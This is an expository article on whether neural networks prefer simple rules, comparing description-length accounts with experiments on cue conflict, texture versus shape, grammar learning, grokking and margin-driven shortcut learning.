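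Another experiment with two perfect cues had an equally one-sided result. As *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Telling 0 from 1 is surely the simpler task by any reasonable measure. Every network they trained relied on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change its answers. The 2026 paper analysed the main components of such networks and found that they do generally respond to the photograph. A network can apparently learn something about a cue that does not visibly affect its answers, so behavioural tests show which cue it uses but may miss others it has learned.

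### What the parameter counts measure

The number of weights in a network puts an upper limit on the description length of the rule it computes. If each weight takes 32 bits, the 1,200 weights for colour come to 38,400 bits and the 17,600 for shape to 563,200, plus the code that runs the network. Either rule could have a far shorter description, so comparing the two upper limits doesn't show which rule is shorter.

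For these images the limits are probably very loose. A computer program drew every picture from a list of values for colour, shape, scale, orientation and position. Another program could therefore recognise any of the cues by drawing every possible picture, comparing each with the one it was given, and reporting the relevant value when they match. It would be slow, but its length would be almost the same whichever cue it reported. If the drawing code fills a page or so, no cue needs more than tens of thousands of bits. By comparison, the 273,000 weights that were too few for orientation take up about 8.7 million bits.

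Colour is still very likely the simplest of the four, because a program can read it from any pixel that isn't black. The order of shape, scale and orientation is much less certain. Their description lengths in an ordinary programming language might be nearly equal, even though they differ greatly in difficulty for a ResNet20.

The counts measure how big a network of this family has to be before ordinary training finds the rule. That size depends on the network's design, since a convolutional network is built to handle objects that change position but not objects that rotate. It also depends on SGD, which might fail to find a rule that a small network could represent. Both factors presumably also affect which cue a network picks up from the diagonal images. Some agreement between the counts and the preferences is therefore unsurprising, and using a network to measure simplicity for networks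 raises a problem of circularity.

Network size is a reasonable proxy for simplicity for some purposes. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses a small network to detect shortcuts, on the assumption that a hard problem is unlikely to have a solution easy enough for that network to learn. Size is a reasonable proxy there because a detector only needs to find cues that are easy for networks. But the claim that a network correctly applied a description-length prior requires a measurement in bits, such as the two-part code that Marty and colleagues use.

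### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known claim about cue preference is that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, favour texture over shape. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Given a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50, a standard network, assigned 63.9% of its confidence to "Indian elephant", whereas people usually say "cat". The same network design learned to rely on shape when trained on a stylised version of ImageNet, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture.

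Simplicity is a popular explanation for why image networks seem to rely on texture. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), for example, cites earlier work for the point that textures are simpler for convolutional networks to learn. This would be a case of the simplicity prior at work only if the networks do rely on texture and texture is the simpler cue, and more recent experiments cast doubt on both conditions.

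Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in the cue-conflict test. The added textures include colour and pieces of outline. They also cover the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture than for the shape. Because the test sets two cues against each other, a network's answer may depend on which cue is more conspicuous in that image.

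*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the score doesn't show how well a network recognises either shapes or textures. The score is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of all correct answers, shape or texture. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average. People had trouble too, and often disagreed about what the textures were.

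Burgert and colleagues tested what happens when a cue is missing, rather than when cues conflict. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter, or cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. Shuffling nine squares disrupts an object's overall shape, and shuffling 36 also disrupts the shapes of its parts. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
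|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

These results suggest that the older kind of network relies mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance. But by the researchers' measurements, a filter of almost the same strength left about half the texture, so the 79.5% figure may understate how much the network needs texture. Shuffling also creates false edges, which could account for part of the drop to 27.6%. Still, a network that relied mainly on texture should have done much better on shuffled squares, which keep most of the texture.

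Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They built a new set of images that each show either a clean shape or a clean texture, and checked that people could recognise them. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. Two families of larger vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, lean towards shape.

The preferred cue also varies with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet50 design on several kinds of image and found that it relied most on local shape in everyday photographs, depended more on colour in medical images, and was most sensitive to the loss of texture in satellite images. If networks always used the cue with the shortest description, and the order of the cues were fixed, they should have relied on the same cue each time. But the cues in these datasets are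 not equally informative. Texture may identify a field from above better than its outline does, and a network that selected cues only for accuracy would use texture for that reason.

Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images, don't share an order of preference among cues either. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen of them in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, using images with seven kinds of conflict, such as coarse against fine detail, or an object against a different word printed over it. All fifteen models favored the same cue in only three of the seven conflicts. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers naming the object instead of the printed word ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%, depending on the model's size.

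Description length can't explain some of these preferences. When two objects appeared side by side, Gemma-4-12B named the left one 72.2% of the time. A rule for naming the left object is as long as a rule for naming the right one in any language that treats the two sides alike. Habits learned from the training data seem a more likely cause. Some preferences are also easy to override. Gemma-4-12B based its answer on the printed word only 6.6% of the time when the question was neutral, but 98.7% of the time when the prompt directed it to the text. Its default answers therefore don't reliably show which cues it can use.

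### Is texture simpler than shape?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) provide the most direct evidence in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained networks on images in which shape and texture varied independently, once with shape as the label and once with texture. If texture were the easier cue, networks should have learned it faster or from fewer examples.

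The fairest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, so both tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale. Two standard networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and one of them, AlexNet, did so faster and with less data. Small letters are an unusual texture, and fur or elephant skin could be easier to learn. But the networks could also learn shape on the two other image sets tested, including the cue-conflict images.

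Hermann and colleagues attribute most of the texture preference to the training data and its preparation. Networks usually train on random crops, which may contain as little as 8% of the picture and often cut off part of the object's outline. On the cue-conflict test, a ResNet-50 trained this way gave the shape in 19.5% of the cases where it got either cue right. With centre crops, the figure was 28.4%. It rose to 62.2% when the researchers distorted colours, added blur and noise, used larger crops and trained for longer, though accuracy on ordinary photographs fell somewhat. Random crops make shape a less reliable cue, so they could lead a network to use texture more even if it had no preference for simple rules.

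These experiments measured use, sensitivity and speed of learning. None measured the description length of a texture rule or a shape rule, so they don't show which is shorter. Hermann's images have separate labels for the two cues, so someone could at least make the kind of estimate that Scimeca and colleagues made for colour, by looking for the smallest network that learns each cue. The result would still be a count of weights in one family of networks, and for the Navon figures there is little reason to expect texture to need fewer weights than shape.

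## How more data can make the general rule the shortest

Under partial underdetermination, the description of the shortcut's errors gets longer as examples accumulate, while the rule itself stays the same length. With enough examples, a longer but more accurate rule can give a shorter total description. Marty and colleagues used this idea to predict how many examples a network would need before it switched from one cue to another, then trained networks of the same kind to see when the switch happened.

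### The two-part code

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a rule, followed by whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels exactly. The rule assigns a probability to each possible label, and sending a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The correct label therefore takes only 0.014 bits if the rule assigns it a probability of 99%, but 6.6 bits if the rule assigns it 1%.

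When the labels are partly random, every rule incurs some of this cost, so it makes no difference to the choice. Without it, the expected total is

total cost = L + N × d

where L is the rule's description length, N is the number of training examples, and d is the average number of bits per label that the rule wastes compared with the true probabilities. With few examples, L dominates the total and a short rule can win even if it is inaccurate. With many, N × d dominates and accuracy decides.

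Unlike the Occam bound, which covered only rules that fit every example, the two-part code allows exceptions at a price.

### The crossover size

Take a short rule with length L₁ and excess cost d₁, and a longer, more accurate rule with length L₂ and excess cost d₂. Their totals are equal when L₁ + N × d₁ = L₂ + N × d₂, which gives the crossover size:

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂)

In the running example, the colour rule takes 20 bits and the shape rule 200. Suppose there are only two labels and shape always predicts them correctly, so d₂ is zero. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the best colour rule gives its answer a probability of 90%. Encoding the labels with this rule takes an average of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits per image. The shape rule is 180 bits longer, so it gives the shorter total description after 180 / 0.469 ≈ 384 images.

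| Colour agrees with the label | Excess bits per image | Crossover size | Mismatched images by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 384 | 38 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 2,228 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 15,800 | 16 |
| 100% | 0 | never | 0 |

As mismatches become rarer, the crossover size grows without limit. When there are no mismatches, the data fully underdetermine the rule. The colour rule then needs no extra bits to encode exceptions, so adding more such data never makes the general rule the shortest.

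The last column changes much less than the crossover size. Rarer exceptions take more bits each to encode, so fewer of them are needed to make up the 180-bit difference. With 10,000 matched images, adding just 17 mismatched ones could make the general rule the shorter option.

### Measuring a rule's length from a learning curve

Marty and colleagues estimated the lengths of real networks' rules using prequential coding, which measures how much data a network needs to learn a rule.

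In prequential coding, the sender transmits the labels one at a time and never transmits the rule. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train a network on that label, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the second. They repeat this for each remaining label, training on all the labels sent so far. The early labels take many bits because the network has learned little. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network from them, so the transmission has in effect delivered both the labels and the network.

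Marty and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode all the labels with the final network. The remainder is their estimate of the rule's length. On a graph of loss against number of examples, it is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If a network's loss is 1 bit per label on the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits on the next 100 and 0.1 bits from then on, the estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 130 bits.

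Training a new network for every label would take too long, so they trained networks at a limited number of dataset sizes, spaced further and further apart, and used each one to encode the next block of labels. To measure one cue at a time, they shuffled the others so that only that cue predicted the label. They also allowed for partly learned rules. In the example above, a network that stopped learning after the first 100 examples would have a length of only 50 bits but would keep losing 0.5 bits per label. For each dataset size, they predicted that the network would use the rule, fully or partly learned, with the lowest total of length and loss.

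This gives an estimate of a rule's length in bits, unlike Scimeca and colleagues' weight counts. It is still somewhat circular, since a rule counts as short if this particular network learns it from few examples. But the lengths come from networks that saw one useful cue at a time, and they are tested against what a network does when it has several.

### Coloured digits

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In the first scenario, each digit was red or green, and the colour agreed with the label in 75% of the images, while the digit's shape always determined the label. A rule that uses only colour therefore needs about 0.81 more bits per image to encode the labels than a rule that uses shape. Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes and measured how much accuracy each network lost when they shuffled the colours or the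 digits among the test images.

Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on many relied on shape. The switch happened at about the training-set size the two-part code predicted. However, it was gradual, and networks near the crossover used both cues. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate rules uses only one type of cue.

A single match could be luck, so Marty and colleagues varied the conditions. When colour was a less reliable guide to the label, the networks stopped relying on it sooner, as the formula implies. Across all configurations, including those of a second scenario with a different pair of rules, the predicted and observed crossover sizes had a correlation of 0.976. They also report that the predicted sizes were close to the observed ones. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because it would be just as high if every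 prediction were doubled.

This is the best quantitative evidence that networks trade length against accuracy in roughly the way MDL requires. It comes from one partly artificial task and one small type of network, because each length estimate requires training many networks from scratch. The cues were also easy to separate, but cues in ordinary photographs often aren't. Perhaps a network simply relies on whichever cue it can use more accurately at a given dataset size. This weaker explanation might fit the results nearly as well. It would also produce a switch from colour to shape, and an earlier one when colour is less reliable, so the correlation alone doesn't rule it out.

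### Whether the early choice is a mistake

Marty and colleagues write that relying on a shortcut or memorising when data are scarce "is not a failure of the learner". They consider memorisation rational when there are too few examples to justify the length of a description of any structured rule.

At 100 images, choosing the colour rule is consistent with the learner's own standard. Colour takes 20 + 47 = 67 bits, and shape takes 200. The ten or so mismatched images are evidence for shape, but not enough to outweigh the difference in length between the rules. This doesn't settle whether the difference should be that large, since a learner whose prior gave the two rules equal length would choose shape after the first mismatched image.

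The defence also holds only up to the crossover. At 4,000 images the colour rule takes about 1,900 bits and the shape rule still takes 200, so description length cannot justify the continued use of colour seen in some networks. The crossover also depends on the network as well as the data. Marty and colleagues suggest, for example, that pretraining could shorten the intended rule for a given network, so that the crossover would happen with fewer images.

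### When simplicity protects the intended rule

In the first scenario, the intended rule is longer and more accurate than the shortcut. If a third rule is even longer and more accurate, a preference for short rules can lead the network to keep the intended one.

Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, as before, but the people who labelled the images made mistakes in 2% of them. The shape rule now disagrees with those labels and costs about 0.141 bits per image. Suppose also that each image has a serial number in the corner, from which a rule of 2,000 bits can work out every label, including the mistaken ones. The total costs in bits are:

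| Training images | Colour (20 bits) | Shape (200 bits) | Serial number (2,000 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 214 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 489 | 341 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 46,920 | 14,344 | 2,000 |

The shape rule gives the shortest description of the data when there are between about 550 and 12,700 images. The learner uses colour when there are fewer images and serial numbers when there are more, though the serial numbers will be useless on images from anywhere else. Marty and colleagues call the ends of such a range N_min and N_max.

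They tested the upper end in their second scenario. Colour now agreed with the label exactly half the time, so colour alone could not predict it. They also flipped 15% of the labels at random, which limited the digit rule to 85% accuracy. Finally, they added a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of 100 patterns. Red stood for one label with half of the patterns and for the other label with the rest. A network that learned all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label, even the flipped ones.

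Reliance on digit shape was highest at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, the networks switched to relying on the watermark. As predicted, this switch required more data when there were more patterns and less data when there was more label noise.

So a shortcut does not have to be shorter than the intended rule, although Yang and colleagues define shortcuts as shorter. The watermark rule is long and complicated, but it predicts well on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. A stronger preference for simplicity would have helped in this scenario but done harm in the first.

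Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can work as a form of regularisation, which keeps a learner from fitting too closely. This advice is hard to follow in practice because designers would have to know where the right range of data ends, and anyone who knows about the watermark can crop it out instead.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same order of events in quite different tasks. In one, a transformer received sequences of coloured balls, each sequence drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and had to predict the next ball. It could count the colours so far, a general method that works for any urn, or it could memorise the training urns and identify which one a sequence came from, which is more accurate for those urns but fails for new ones.

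With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first used the general method and switched to the memorised urns later in training. Every training sequence was new, so longer training also meant more data. More urns delayed the switch, presumably because a longer list takes more bits. The researchers modelled this as a trade-off between loss and complexity, and their model closely matched the transformers' predictions in this task and two others. They fitted its three adjustable parameters to the transformers' behaviour, so the match is less impressive than a prediction from independent measurements, but it also held in conditions they had not used for fitting.

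### Grammar and the variety of sentences

In the coloured-digit experiments, the network stopped using the shortcut only when the training data included counterexamples. A simplicity prior can also favour a general rule when every training example fits both rules, if the general rule shortens the description of the rest of the data.

English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "my zebras by the yak swim". A network could learn this hierarchical rule, which depends on sentence structure, or a linear rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. In "my zebra by the yak swims", both nouns are singular, so both rules give "swims". In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on ambiguous sentences like this and tested them on sentences where the rules give different verb forms.

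Two training sets had 50,000 sentences each. One contained 120 sentence types, where a type is a sequence of categories such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", and the other contained 12. Transformers trained on 120 types chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost every time. Those trained on 12 types did so about half the time, which means they followed neither rule. Since the sets were the same size, the variety of types must have made the difference.

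To explain this, Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars that could generate the training sentences, and scored each grammar by its prior probability and the probability it assigned to the sentence types. The prior penalises a grammar for each additional symbol and rule. Taking logarithms turns the score into a two-part code, one part for the grammar and one for the data. The table gives their results in bits.

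| Grammar | Grammar length, 120 types | Data cost, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 293 |
| Linear | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 317 |
| List of every sentence type | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 449 |
| Any category may follow any other | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 248 |

For the varied set, the hierarchical grammar has the lowest total because it is 364 bits shorter than the linear one, which outweighs its slightly worse fit to the data. A hierarchical grammar can define a noun phrase once and reuse it wherever one may occur, while a linear grammar builds sentences strictly left to right and has to repeat much of that material for each position. With 120 types, the linear grammar needed 63 rules and the hierarchical one 38. With 12 types there is little to reuse, and the grammar with the lowest total lets any category follow any other.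 It therefore has no agreement rule, which is consistent with the transformers' lack of preference.

The transformers had to predict every word in the sentence, and the grammar that contains the linear rule, "agree with the nearest noun", is longer as a whole than the one that contains a rule about subjects. This reverses the usual assumption that shortcuts are simpler, although the linear rule may be simpler when stated alone.

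If that is the reason, the hierarchical rule should lose its advantage when a network has less of the sentence to predict. Ahuja and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared five training objectives on five language tasks, including turning statements into questions. Only language modelling, in which a network predicts every word from the words before it, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Another objective only required the network to read a statement and name the verb that should begin the question. Choosing the first auxiliary verb gives the right answer on the training sentences, and networks trained this way did much worse on sentences where the first auxiliary is the wrong choice.

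The Bayesian comparison uses only two training sets, and Ahuja and colleagues describe the result as a correlation. They wrote the grammars by hand, although the main comparisons came out the same way when they varied the strength of the prior. The hierarchical grammar also beats the linear one by 24 bits on the 12-type set, so comparing only those two would wrongly predict hierarchical behaviour there. The explanation depends on including the grammar without agreement.

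The networks also learned both rules, whereas an MDL learner would keep one and discard the other. Partway through training on the question task, one network was right on 30% of the sentences on which the rules differ. By removing some of its attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, the researchers obtained a smaller network that was right on all of them. By removing others, they obtained one that always followed the linear rule. They could still find both smaller networks at the end of training. When they added 10,000 training sentences that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear-rule network inside the trained one.

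*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that the kind of sentence mattered as well as the variety. The researchers trained transformers from 50 random starting points on both the question task and a second task, copying statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements had such a clause, most of the networks learned the rule. Copying a statement gives no direct evidence about which verb begins a question, but a network can predict the words of these statements more easily if it represents their structure.

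When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the network's random starting point. Networks whose behaviour settled followed either the hierarchical rule or the linear rule throughout, while others swung between the two during training. A learner that minimised description length would choose the same rule every time, except in a tie. When two grammars have similar total description lengths, small random differences in training may determine which one a network learns.

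### From memorising to a general rule in arithmetic

The shortest way to fit a very small dataset may be to list the answers, as in Yang and colleagues' string example. Unlike the colour rule, such a list grows with the data, so with enough data of the same kind it will no longer be the shortest way to fit every training example.

Networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes replace memorised answers with a general method long after they have fitted the training data. Researchers call this grokking. One example is addition modulo 113, where the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. A network trained on some of them may answer every training pair correctly and fail on the rest, then begin to get the rest right much later in training.

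Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so listing it takes about 6.8 bits. If the general method took 10,000 bits (an arbitrary figure), it would be shorter than the list from about 1,500 examples onwards. This is the same crossover formula, with the list treated as a rule that has no fixed length and grows by 6.8 bits per example.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation of the same form, but based on a different measure, the size of a network's weights. They trained their networks with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and called a mechanism inside a network efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising mechanism needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general mechanism already handles the new examples. Above some critical dataset size, the general mechanism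 should therefore be more efficient. On this account, grokking takes time because the network learns the general mechanism more slowly.

They checked the first part by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. For equally confident answers, the weights in these networks grew with the size of the dataset, while the weights in networks that had learned the general method did not.

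A more surprising prediction was that networks would lose the general method if they were trained further on too little data. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to do every sum from the full dataset, then continued training them on a small part of it. Nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the general method. Yet below a certain dataset size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on sums outside it fell almost to zero. This threshold hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay, again as predicted.

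Varma and colleagues also expected that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly settled at partial accuracy. But the critical size depended on how the network started. Networks that had started with the general method reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. A learner that simply chose the most efficient rule would not depend on its starting point, and Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". They also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, which their account does not explain.

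In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured description length more directly than weight size does. They simplified each network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with ordinary file-compression software. On the same kind of arithmetic, the compressed size rose while networks memorised and fell as they learned the general method. Networks trained without any penalty on complexity never learned the general method, and their compressed size stayed large. We would expect this pattern from a description-length account, but the compressed sizes are only upper limits on description length, and they were too large for an Occam-type bound to guarantee anything about accuracy.

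Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, offer another sign that the general method is shorter than the list of answers. They estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. For division modulo 113, with half of the possible examples in the training set, listing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, which would fill a network of about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that got nearly all training and test examples right had slightly fewer weights than that.

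The amount of data needed also varies with the task. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained very small transformers to compute ab + cd modulo 10 for single digits. With 10% of the 10,000 possible inputs, none of five networks learned the general method. With 20%, three did, and with 40%, all five did. When the modulus was 7, 10% was enough for all three networks tested. Answers modulo 10 take more bits to list than answers modulo 7, which should favour the general method, so the length of the list can't explain why modulo 10 needed more data. The general method for modulo 10 must be harder for this network to represent or to find.

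The two-part code leaves out how hard a rule is to find, but this difficulty affects what networks learn. In Song and Ye's experiments, many networks had more than enough room to memorise the training answers and still learned the general method without memorising first. To find out why, Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and how long they took to learn division. Small networks learned division faster than they could memorise. Larger networks memorised faster, and the size at which memorising became quicker was a fairly good guide to where grokking began. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a measure of complexity, which ranks the solutions that fit the data, and the dynamics of training, which determine when a network moves from one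 solution to another.

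## Shortcuts that a description-length prior would reject

Description length doesn't measure how hard a rule is to find, so training can end with a rule that a minimum description length (MDL) learner would reject. By the standard of description length, a model fails most clearly when it relies on a shortcut even though another rule is just as short and more accurate.

### A perfect cue left unused

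The simplest example comes from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, by Puli, Zhang and colleagues. Each example in their task is a list of 300 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The first number is the shortcut cue, which is always 10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The second number is the label itself, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear model is trained on the task. It multiplies each number by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. It could solve the task perfectly by putting all its weight on the second number.

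Puli and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, and it classified all of them correctly. They tested it on new data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model was right on about 90% of the new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. A model that relied more on the second number than on the first would have scored at least 50% on both groups.

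The paper does not measure description length, but it is easy to estimate. The shortcut rule and the intended rule each read one of the 300 numbers and answer with its sign or the opposite sign, which takes log₂ 300 + 1 ≈ 9 bits to specify. The intended rule has no exceptions, while the shortcut rule has about 100 among the 1,000 training examples, which add about 469 bits to the encoding of the labels. Since the rules are equally long, the crossover size is zero, and an MDL learner would drop the shortcut at the first exception.

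The trained model did even worse than the shortcut rule because it used the noise to fit the exceptions, and the noise in new examples then caused errors. On new data from the training source, where the shortcut agrees with the label nine times in ten, the model's accuracy works out at 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. The shortcut alone would have scored 90%, and the intended rule 100%. Unlike the colour network, then, the model did badly even in distribution.

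The Occam bound also gives a minimum length for the rule the model learned. If a rule of L bits fits all 1,000 examples but is wrong on 16% of new ones, then, with δ = 0.05 as before, 0.16 ≤ (L × 0.693 + 3.0) / 1,000 unless the sample was unlucky. L is then at least 227 bits in any language fixed before the data arrived, while the language used above can express a rule that makes no errors in 9 bits.

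### Why small weights favour the shortcut

Puli and colleagues explain the result using the margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the true label. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after every answer is correct. When some linear rule fits all the data, the weights gradually approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

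This criterion depends heavily on the scale of a cue. The intended cue needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut cue is ten times larger, so it needs a weight of 0.1, and the sum is 0.01. But the shortcut gives every exception a negative margin, which the model has to correct in some other way.

It can do so with the noise, which is a different random pattern of 298 numbers for each example. If the model adds a small multiple of one exception's pattern to its weights, all 298 terms push that exception's margin in the same direction, but they mostly cancel on any other example.

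By a rough calculation, memorising a single exception adds little to the weights. With a shortcut weight of 0.15, ordinary examples have a margin of 1.5 and the exception has a margin of −1.5. To raise the exception's margin to 1, the noise weights need a sum of squares of about 2.5² / 298 = 0.021. They typically shift the other margins by about 0.14, and by just under 0.5 in the worst of 999 cases, so all of those margins stay above 1. The total sum of squares for the shortcut plus one memorised exception is therefore 0.15² + 0.021 ≈ 0.04, compared with 1 for the intended rule.

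Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the exceptions are few relative to the number of noise coordinates, and the shortcut's scale is large enough, the maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut more influence than the intended cue. The solution then classifies fewer than half of new exceptions correctly. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

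However, the theorem may not cover the experiment. It requires the number of coordinates to be at least a constant times k × ln(3n), where k is the number of exceptions and n is the number of examples. In the experiment, k × ln(3n) is about 800 and there were 300 coordinates, but the theorem does not give the value of the constant. The rough calculation also comes out differently with 100 exceptions. Raising each exception by 2 requires noise weights with a sum of squares of about 4 × 100 / 298 ≈ 1.3, which is already more than the intended rule needs.

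The model may instead have been far from the maximum-margin solution when training stopped, because the direction of the weights settles much more slowly than the loss falls. Early in training, the shortcut's contribution to the output grows about 80 times as fast as the intended cue's. Its scale alone would make this factor 100, but its exceptions reduce it to 80. Either way, the cause is the shortcut's scale, which has almost no effect on the length of a rule that uses it.

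### Changing the loss

The margin explanation suggests that a model's margins can show whether it relies on the shortcut. A model that uses the intended cue can give every example exactly the same margin, whereas one that relies on the shortcut tends to have large margins on ordinary examples and small ones on exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that, with fewer coordinates than training examples, a linear model with equal margins on all of them must use the intended cue alone. Any other solution would need random noise to satisfy more equations than there are weights, which has probability zero.

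They therefore tested loss functions that discourage very large margins. One of their own design follows the usual loss up to a chosen margin and then rises. Another, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for different reasons, penalizes the square of the model's output. On the linear task, such losses gave nearly perfect accuracy after the shortcut was reversed. A neural network trained on the same task scored below chance with the usual loss and 100% with the margin-limiting ones.

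They also tried four of these losses on three standard datasets: celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour (CelebA), photographs of landbirds and waterbirds (Waterbirds), and online comments labelled as toxic or not (CivilComments). The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, when they tuned the training without knowing each example's group.

| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
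|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin-limiting losses (range of four) | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

A new loss function leaves the data and the length of every rule unchanged, so it should have made little difference if networks chose shortcuts only because the shortcuts were shorter. The gains are good evidence that something else also contributed, but they don't show that margins were the whole cause. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the models still misclassified between a fifth and a third of the worst group. With the usual loss, tuning the learning rate and the penalty on large weights also changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think large values of these settings have a similar effect because they stop the margins from growing without limit.

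### A noisy line and perfect slabs

In the linear task, both cues were equally simple in form. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks would rely on a less accurate cue because it was simpler. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs to make the best use of it.

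Each example in the dataset had 50 cues. One was a "noisy linear" cue, for which a single cut-off gave the right label 95% of the time. This cue contained no information about the label for the 10% of examples near the cut-off. The other 49 were "7-slab" cues, in which the two labels alternated across seven bands. Each slab cue determined the label completely, but a classifier needed six cut-offs to use it.

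Six fully connected networks of different sizes reached 94–95% on new data, the accuracy that the noisy linear cue alone allows. When Shah and colleagues randomised that cue, accuracy fell to chance, while randomising all 49 slab cues had no effect. The networks could learn the slab cues, since the same designs scored 100% when trained on those cues alone. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help.

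Here the shortcut is the shorter rule, so whether MDL favours it depends on the amount of data. If each cut-off takes 10 bits, a slab rule is about 50 bits longer than the linear one. The linear rule leaves one example in ten undecided, and each of those labels takes one bit to record, which averages 0.1 bits per example. The slab rule therefore gives the shorter total description above about 500 examples. Shah and colleagues had enough data for networks to learn the slabs perfectly on their own, which in 50 dimensions almost certainly means more than 500 examples. The networks got 98–99.9% of the training examples right, so, like the linear model, they must have memorised most of the cases that the linear cue couldn't settle.

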